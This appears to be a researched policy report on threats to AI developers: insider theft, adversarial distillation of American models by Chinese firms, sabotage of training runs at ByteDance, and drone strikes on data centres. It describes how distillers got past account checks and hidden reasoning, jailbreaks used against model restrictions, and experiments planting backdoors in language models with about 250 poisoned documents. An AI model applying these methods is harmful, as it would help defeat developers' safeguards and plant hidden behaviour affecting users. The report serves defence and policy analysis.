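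The experts considered attacks on people the most serious threat. They also rated several methods as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, including finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking employees and learning from people who have left. Such attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes. An AI company's own tools can also be a weakness, since a coding assistant with access to all the company's code may show employees things they aren't supposed to see.

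These ratings are rougher than the ones in the study of weights. The experts judged whether each method was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore mostly reflects agreement that an attack could work rather than how likely it is to succeed. The sample of twenty people is also small.

The study proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to the attacker class of the same number and added to the measures that protect the weights. The main defence, which gets stricter from ISL2 upwards, is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person, team and computer only the information they need, so that few people know the whole. This might have limited what Ding could take. His work centred on software for GPUs, yet three of the seven categories of information he took were about TPUs, even though Google says it restricted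 such documents to employees whose duties related to them.

ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice and cost little. ISL3 is meant to stop insiders like Ding. At this level, the company formally classifies its information, separates its networks and runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. The researchers think leading developers could start on this now. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works. Staff would go through government-style vetting and work in isolated, shielded facilities, with limits on their travel and communication, and the company might need the government's help.

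Compartments also slow research down, because a researcher who can't see what another team has tried may repeat its failures or miss a useful combination of ideas. According to the study, this conflict is likely to be sharper than it is for weights, since a company can lock up a file without restricting every conversation. Compartments don't prevent all leaks either. The American atomic bomb project used them, and Soviet spies still got its secrets. Suppose strict compartments across all of a leader's research cut the growth in its algorithmic efficiency from threefold a year to twofold. After a year, the leader would have two thirds of the effective compute it could have had, a loss about as large as the gain a follower four months behind would get from stealing everything.

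## The distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, requires only the ability to use that model, whereas Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to copy its secrets. Much distillation is legitimate. Companies distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers business customers a tool for doing so. But since early 2025 American companies, and later the US government, have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission.

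### How a rival distils a model

Anthropic does not sell its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese developers get access through resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations. A reseller forwards its customers' questions through accounts opened under false identities, then sends back the answers. This is a mature business. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the top seller of Claude access has made over 50,000 sales, and that one large reseller budgets for banned accounts as a normal operating expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Many of the customers have no interest in training a model. According to Lawfare, they include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists.

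Next, the developer picks a skill and writes a very large number of questions that exercise it. It saves the model's answers and, if possible, the chain of thought (the steps the model works through before it answers). Many American developers hide these steps to prevent such copying. Anthropic says that DeepSeek got around the restriction by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

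The developer then trains its own model, the student, on what it has collected. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the American model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the American model can grade the student's attempts at a task. Checking a sum takes little ability, but CNAS points out that only a very capable model can judge whether the student has correctly converted a whole codebase into another programming language. The American model can also invent practice tasks and clean up other training data. Because the American model runs on American chips, using it for this work leaves the developer's own chips free for other uses.

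### What transfers well

Coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning in mathematics and science probably transfer best through distillation, because a developer can pose many tasks of this kind and check many of the answers automatically. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. CNAS says distillation could explain this pattern, but so could a decision by Chinese companies to spend their limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

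General ability on unfamiliar problems should be harder to copy, because no list of questions covers it. Copying the ability to do very long tasks also takes much more output. A task that takes a model 10 million tokens uses as much output as a thousand tasks of 10,000 tokens each, but gives the student model only one example to learn from.

Distillation may not transfer a model's safeguards at all. A model trained only on Claude's answers to programming questions learns nothing about which requests Claude refuses. Anthropic therefore warns that distilled models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

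The student model also has to be capable already, so distillation can't replace the large training run that comes first. A model with stronger pre-training learns more from reinforcement learning because it can solve more of the problems it is given.

### The allegations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers, according to a Reuters report in The News. According to Just Security's summary of the letter, DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Google reported the same day that one campaign had used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract its model's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

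Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February. It alleged that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new Claude during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

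The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported came later. In a letter of 10 June to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext. That is about 640,000 a day, or an average of only about 26 for each of the almost 25,000 accounts. A busy human customer could easily send that many, so Anthropic could hardly have spotted the campaign by looking at one account at a time.

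On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI jointly published a warning about these campaigns, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had named. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it ordered them.

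| Accuser | Date in 2026 | Accused | Alleged extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic | 23 February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | 23 February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | 10 June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | All of these, plus StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

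Outsiders can't check the companies' figures, because the evidence is in private logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and advocates tighter limits on chip exports to China, which it says the distillation campaigns justify. Still, OpenAI describes similar behaviour, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error is a reason for caution about the rest of the list. They also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, which would help MiniMax but isn't distillation.

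Beijing denies the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's questions, nor had Alibaba immediately commented on the June letter. DeepSeek has acknowledged in a paper that it used external data to improve R1, according to Mahmood, who testified to the House committee in April.

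### How much of the followers' progress it explains

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development, which they infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless distillation helped them. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who urged Chinese AI companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts". China has relatively few firms that sell expert-written training data and practice tasks, so its developers may be getting these from American models instead.

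CNAS argues that the amount of distilled data is large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI put the whole supervised fine-tuning dataset of DeepSeek's R1 at only 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the distilled tokens would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the size of the dataset.

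MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, fewer than R1's dataset contained. MiniMax could have built a large part of its post-training on what it took, but the known Claude traffic could account for much less of DeepSeek's. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, and DeepSeek allegedly used other American models too.

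Others think most of the Chinese developers' progress comes from their own research. Distillation doesn't give them a model design, a pre-trained model or the engineering to train on thousands of chips. DeepSeek described its reinforcement learning for R1 in *Nature*, so other researchers can examine at least part of its own contribution. Companies in countries allied with the United States can openly buy access to Claude and GPT, yet few have come as close to the frontier as the Chinese developers. That suggests the American models' answers are easier to get than the people and chips needed to train on them. Even Anthropic claims only that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

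Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that distillation can come late in training. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, in June 2026. Moonshot released K3 in July and claimed that it matched Fable 5, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had only weeks to collect and use the data. The data could have improved the last stage of K3's training but is unlikely to have contributed to the months of work before it.

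Measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the model twice, with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, outside analysts can't do this because they don't have the starting model, the rest of the training data or the distilled answers, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has found that distillation improved public models on particular benchmarks, but its measurements were limited. Distillation probably gives real help to developers who can already train a strong model, though nobody has shown how many months it saves them.

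### Whether a follower can pass its source

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He is mostly right about pure imitation. Training a student model to reproduce another model's answers moves it toward that model's level, but by the time the developer has collected the data, trained the student and released it, the leader usually has a better model.

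A developer can get around this limit by throwing out wrong answers and combining the best of several models. The agencies say the Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model. The student might then beat all of its sources at a particular skill. Reinforcement learning can improve it further when a program can check whether an answer is correct, because the student can then be rewarded for solving problems that the American model could not.

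From that point the follower is doing its own research with its own chips, and distillation has only brought it there sooner. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious strategic threat, says it helps China remain "an even faster follower". But CNAS also worries that a distilled model that is good enough at AI research could speed up the development of its successor. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. One company's gains can also reach the rest of China's industry, since other developers can distil its model without evading anyone's restrictions.

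A leader can avoid distillation by keeping its best model private. This protects the lead better than any filter on public access, but the leader gives up the revenue and experience it would get from customers.

### Account checks, hidden reasoning and altered answers

AI companies have started by checking their customers' identities more carefully. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories distillers had most often exploited to open false accounts. The US agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their usage limit as soon as someone opens them. According to Lawfare, resellers produce fake IDs to get around identity checks, and if that fails, they send agents to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the checks in person.

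No company sees a whole campaign. A rival can reach Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share its customers' questions and answers with the models' developers. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation. CNAS finds that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows such cooperation. It proposes that the government clarify the law and that companies share digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that they can match prompts without revealing the text.

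Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful to a distiller, but a model can still write a plausible explanation after the fact, as DeepSeek's prompts to Claude showed. Companies can also degrade the answers themselves. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style or a weaker model, without telling them.

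This could work well against a confirmed distiller, which would have to test the quality of everything it collected. The agencies say that Chinese companies already run such tests. It is riskier when a company only suspects someone, because an innocent customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Distillers who hide among ordinary customers make that choice harder.

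### The government's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation. He accused actors based mostly in China of using jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. TechRadar reports that the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

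Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. The Alibaba campaign supports him so far, because according to Anthropic it began the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it.

Sanctions could have more effect, but current export law is poorly suited to distillation. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology but doesn't currently treat a model's answers as a controlled item. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the department, told Fortune. (An API lets other software send questions to a model.) The Remote Access Security Act, which was still in committee in June, would give the department power over remote access.

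Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would authorise financial sanctions on distillers and have the State Department publish a list of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. CNAS supports both bills but wants the president to act sooner under emergency powers. Under its proposal, he would first impose financial sanctions on resellers and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, he would impose full financial sanctions on them.

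That last threat would probably worry Alibaba, which does business around the world. It would worry a small reseller less, because it can dissolve and reappear under a new name. CNAS also wants to keep the limits on chip exports, because distillation doesn't remove the need for compute.

### Whether it is theft

Many of the accusers call distillation stealing. FDD, another Washington think tank, uses the word in the title of *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), and the House bill also has it in its title. But a distiller leaves the original model where it is and gets answers that the company sells to other customers every day. The clearest offence is how the distiller gets access. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may break American computer crime law, however a court would rule on training on the answers.

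The accusers are also open to a charge of hypocrisy. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one suit covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic argues that this was fair use. Elon Musk admitted in court that his American company xAI had also trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation wouldn't cover xAI, because it applies only to models built for a foreign adversary or for entities under that adversary's jurisdiction.

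How the law classifies distillation matters less to a company's lead than what the company can still do about it. A company that discovers a distiller can ban its accounts, degrade the answers it receives or withhold the next model from it, options that the owner of stolen weights doesn't have against the thief.

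## The sabotaged training runs at ByteDance and what they show about sabotage from within

Unlike stealing or distilling a model, sabotage sets back the developer's own work. In the best-documented case so far, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with its training of AI models. The intern, a Peking University student named Tian Keyu, admits that he stopped another intern's programs. Former colleagues accuse him of a much longer and more elaborate campaign.

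### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

The public heard of the case through rumours two months after the dismissal. On 18 October 2024, messages in several WeChat groups claimed that harmful code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance gets Suxtnet'd, Taiwan Healthcare and Internet Democracy*. Fortune (2024) reported that other posts put the damage at up to $10 million.

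The next day, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with training for a research project in its commercial technology team, but said this had not affected its commercial projects or its large models, according to Futurism. It called the rumours about 8,000 chips and millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

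In November, ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance said that the interference took place in June and July and that Tian was unhappy with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode (2024). The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the main damages claim and the demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

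If a chip costs $2 an hour, wasting 8,000 chips for two months would cost about $23 million, which fits the larger rumour. The $1.1 million ByteDance asked for would pay for only about 380 chips over the same period. That is closer to the scale of a research project than of a flagship model, although a company can't always prove its whole loss in court.

### Three accounts of the sabotage

Tian gave his version of events on a podcast in October 2026, shortly after news broke that he had raised nearly $30 million for an AI start-up. Former colleagues responded with a document based on internal records and code. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares both accounts with ByteDance's notices.

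| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June to July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to late July 2024 |
| Method | Wrote and altered code | Stopped or froze programs by hand, using code that GPT wrote for him | Altered shared training software and colleagues' model weights, and killed processes |
| Target | One research project | One other intern's experiments | Two projects |
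| Motive | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | The other intern was taking over colleagues' chips | Wanted the chips for his own project |

The former colleagues say the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used no more than 100 chips. According to them, Tian corrupted the weights of another model that LlamaGen relied on. The team downloaded a fresh copy and the problem disappeared, but nobody found out what had caused it.

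From May the main target was Goku, a video-generation project. At first its training stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and eventually it was so erratic that the team could not do useful experiments. For the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. An anonymous 2024 post quoted by ChinaTalk says the sabotage harmed nearly 30 employees and wasted almost three months of colleagues' work.

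No court has ruled on these claims. 凤凰网科技 looked up three people who signed the document and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, so they were at least in a position to know. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an open report from December 2024, had already made the main allegations, describing five months of sabotage against at least two projects. But former colleagues may have a grudge, and Tian has investors to reassure. ByteDance's figure of two months seems the safest, since the company had the records and little reason to exaggerate how long an intern had fooled it.

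### How his colleagues found him out

According to the former colleagues, the discovery was partly luck. On 30 July a team member investigating another fault found altered code on one machine. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day because it had no other direct evidence. The next day another colleague found a collection of suspicious programs in Tian's directory. The team then compared these programs with the previous months' faults.

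The former colleagues also say that Tian attended the meetings where they discussed the faults, and that he changed his code in response to what he heard. They had opened these meetings to everyone involved because they trusted one another. As in Linwei Ding's case at Google, the company already had records that pointed to the culprit.

An intern could do this because he already had access to the machines. People in the industry told ChinaTalk that a skilled intern could manage it alone at a company with lax security. Some measures that protect weights from theft, such as a cap on outgoing data, would not have helped, because a saboteur does not need to send anything out. ByteDance would have gained more from requiring a second person to approve every change to shared training software, and from automatically comparing the software on each machine with a trusted copy.

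### Four ways to harm a training run

| Type of sabotage | What the developer notices | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the run | A crash, immediately | The work since the last checkpoint, plus repairs |
| Slowing it down | Jobs that hang or take longer than expected | Extra time in proportion to the slowdown |
| Corrupting code, data or weights | A model that learns badly, or nothing at all for weeks | All the work since the corruption began |
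| Planting hidden behaviour | Nothing, until a particular input sets it off | Trust in the finished model, and perhaps a new training run |

Stopping a run does lasting harm only if the saboteur also destroys what the developer needs to restart it. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to a group of machines that his employer had told his department to stop using. He entered a command to delete another department's files, including AI models and their training data, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). The deletion affected about 89 terabytes and halted the department's projects. Wang received five years and ten months in prison, in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models.

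Slowing a run is harder to notice but achieves less. A saboteur who slowed all of a leader's work by 10% would need 1,200 days, more than three years, to delay the leader by four months. A bigger slowdown would work faster, but the developer would be more likely to investigate. If the former colleagues are right, this happened with Goku, where the faults became so frequent that the company had people watching day and night.

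### The cost of finding out late

Corrupted training code can delay a run far more than a crash. In a run planned for 90 days, a crash on day 80 causes a delay of some hours. But if someone corrupts the code on day 20 and the developer notices on day 80, the developer has to go back to the checkpoint from day 20 and repeat 60 days of training, so the run finishes on day 150.

The loss is *d* − *s* days, where *s* is the day the corruption starts and *d* is the day the developer discovers it. A single act of sabotage that sets the leader back 60 days could halve a four-month lead, if the rival kept its speed and the leader had no other run to fall back on.

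If the developer can't tell when the corruption began, or hasn't kept a clean checkpoint from before then, it has to restart training and loses all 80 days. But further training may repair mild damage, and a developer under pressure might prefer to release a slightly worse model on time.

Regular inspections limit the loss. Suppose a developer inspects its code and data once a week, and each inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. On average, it will need five inspections and lose about a month. If each inspection has a one-in-two chance, the average loss falls to about ten days. Better inspections could save the developer more time than faster repairs.

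Researchers may never discover some sabotage. If corrupted code makes a good idea perform badly, they may conclude that the idea doesn't work and abandon it. They would then lose the gains from that idea in every later model too, and restoring an earlier checkpoint would not recover them.

### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

Large training runs often break down. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Meta attributed most of the interruptions to hardware and still kept the run going more than 90% of the time.

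A saboteur who caused one extra crash a day would have raised Meta's average from 7.8 crashes a day to 8.8. If ordinary crashes happen independently, their number typically varies by almost three from day to day, so nobody would notice one more. Over 54 days, the 54 extra crashes would be easier to notice, because chance would typically change the total by only about 20. But Meta would have needed to know how many crashes to expect, and a developer using a new type of chip in a new data centre wouldn't know that.

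A crash is obvious, but 凤凰网科技 explains that when only a few machines out of many malfunction, a team can't easily tell whether the cause is the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. It has to test each possibility with another experiment and wait for the result. Because the faults at ByteDance came and went, the team could not be sure it had fixed anything even when training recovered.

Sabotage is even harder to detect in research than in an established product, because researchers trying a new way to train a model don't know how good the result should be. An innocent mistake in the code can produce the same disappointing result as sabotage, and most researchers have seen far more mistakes than acts of sabotage.

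### What 250 poisoned documents can do

A saboteur may be able to influence what a model learns without access to the developer's machines, because developers collect much of their training data from the public internet. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on this kind of attack, known as data poisoning, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that contained a few documents designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase.

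About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest, according to a summary by two of the paper's co-authors (Davies and Gal, 2025). The poisoned text made up as little as 0.00016% of the training data, or one part in 625,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the data because a rare trigger hardly occurs in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to teach the model a different response.

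The planted behaviour was harmless. The model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, as TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* explains, and otherwise worked normally. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could ruin a frontier training run. To delay the leader, a rival would need to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Damage of that kind probably does depend on the share of poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's overall quality falls as that share rises. If an attacker had to poison even 1% of the data, it would need more than 6,000 times as much text as in the 2025 experiment, or over 1.5 million documents of the same length. That much text would be much harder to get past a developer's filters.

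Frontier models are also far larger than the ones in the experiment, and Qwen3-Max is more than 70 times the size of the largest of them. A real attacker would have to get its documents into the training data, and the backdoor would have to survive post-training and any tests before release. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

A later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), found that backdoor attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to train one to check. They also don't know whether a backdoor would survive the extra stage of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pre-training.

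Their attack planted a fixed piece of text. They did not show that an attacker could plant a more flexible behavior, such as a coding model inserting faults suited to whatever program it is editing. Such a backdoor would matter most to a developer that uses its own models to write training code, since a backdoor in one model could then damage the next.

### Whether any state has sabotaged a frontier run

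There is no public evidence that a state has sabotaged the training of a frontier model. Tian and Wang were employees, and nobody has shown that either acted for a government or competitor. ChinaTalk thought it conceivable that a competitor had paid Tian, but offered no evidence. ByteDance said Tian did not interfere with its large models.

A capable state could probably do what Tian did, and do it more discreetly. States have carried out covert sabotage before, as with Stuxnet in Iran, and they can recruit an employee or get an agent hired. A state's saboteur would have more reason than an angry intern to cause faults slowly enough to avoid attention. The proposal that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence relies on this kind of capability, which no state has publicly demonstrated against an AI developer.

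As with theft, the lack of known cases of sabotage by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. The victim of successful covert sabotage would blame its hardware or its own researchers, and ByteDance commented publicly on its case only after rumours had spread. Still, a campaign that delayed a leading developer by many months should lead to a long period without better models, and the leading American companies kept releasing better models through 2026. If a state has sabotaged them, it has probably not slowed them much.

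## The attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia in 2026

A saboteur inside a company can spoil its training runs for months before anyone finds out, as Tian Keyu's former colleagues say he did at ByteDance. A state with drones or missiles can attack the building that houses the chips without having access to the company. The owner will notice at once, but it can't restart training from a checkpoint without working chips.

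Armies rarely attacked data centres before 2026, although a missile destroyed a backup government data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to RTVI's *Скорбная Data*. Egypt Independent reported that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by August 2026. From 23 September, Russia damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukraine then hit five sites in Russia in October.

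### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

On 1 March, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain, though Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* says it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. It estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

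Amazon Web Services divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which made the whole region unavailable. Iran said it attacked Amazon again on 21 July because the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*.

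In September AWS told customers that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's services were designed to withstand, even those that run across several zones. Before the April failure, most customers there had followed AWS's advice to move their work elsewhere. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS said it had tried every option for recovering what the remaining customers had left there, and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

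### The strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and the state-owned bank Sberbank are Russia's main AI developers. Ukraine attacked both within a week, shortly after Russia began its campaign against Ukrainian data centres. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first strikes but said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion", according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The dates below come from América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*.

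| Date in October | Site | What it housed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, cloud services | A large fire; the whole site shut down |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Internal and cloud services, in over 3,800 racks | Several modules out of operation |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Yandex's third supercomputer | The whole site shut down |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Planned home of Russia's largest supercomputer, due in 2027 | Sberbank confirmed the attack but said its services were running normally |
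| 18 | VK, near St Petersburg | Servers of a social media company | Partial outage |

The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #1* found that the share of Yandex Cloud addresses responding to its checks fell to about 30% of normal.

The effect on AI is less certain. Yandex said it was still assessing the damage at Sasovo and could not confirm whether it could restore the equipment. *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), Meduza's republication of an article from the science publication T-invariant, reports that specialists thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers. Yandex cools its machines with outside air, which may have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning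 them could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

The strikes could set Russian AI back by years, as Meduza's headline suggests, if the chips are beyond repair and Yandex can't find others, but Tom's Hardware expects Yandex to turn to Chinese infrastructure to train its models. Yandex was already far from the frontier. Its strongest machine, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to 101st. The machine's published speed implies that it has at least 1,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 newer ones. Sberbank says Russian developers are only six to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, which seems optimistic for an industry with so few modern chips.

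### What a strike destroys and what it leaves

A data centre needs electricity, cooling and network connections all at once. An attacker can therefore disable it without hitting most of the servers, as Mint points out in an article on the work of Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. If a strike starts a fire, the fire and the water used to put it out can also ruin chips that the explosion missed.

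If the chips survive, the owner can repair the building around them or move them to another one, but both are slow. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates, though the war probably slowed the work. If the chips are destroyed, the owner has to wait for new ones because there is a worldwide backlog. Sanctions make replacement harder still for Yandex, which has to buy through intermediaries at higher prices. A leading American developer could rent chips from a cloud company in the meantime, if one had enough to spare.

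Weights, code and training data survive if the developer keeps copies at another site. When a data centre in Strasbourg caught fire in 2021, many customers lost their data for good because their backups were in the same building, according to DW. In September 2026, a Russian attack destroyed the data centre of the Kyiv hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to a *Scientific American* article relayed by Interfax-Ukraine.

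Copying a checkpoint is easy compared with replacing a data centre. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 16 terabytes, since it includes the numbers needed to resume training as well as the weights. The developer could send it to another site in just over 20 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

Every extra copy of a model gives a thief another place to look, and RAND advises companies to keep track of every copy. But a backup can stay encrypted because nobody needs to run the model from it, so a developer can protect itself against a strike without making theft much easier. The developer also has to store the key at more than one site, or a strike could destroy the only key and make the backup useless.

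### How many months a strike would cost a leader

The delay depends on how much of the developer's compute is in one place. Training is more concentrated than most cloud services because the chips in a run combine their results after every batch, and slow connections would leave them idle. The largest planned AI campuses, such as Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, are meant to grow to about 5 gigawatts. That is some 80 times the size of the Kaluga data centre, which Tom's Hardware puts at 63 megawatts in *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect such campuses to become strategic, high-value targets.

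A training run can span more than one campus. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI companies buy, are easier to spread out because each one needs fewer chips.

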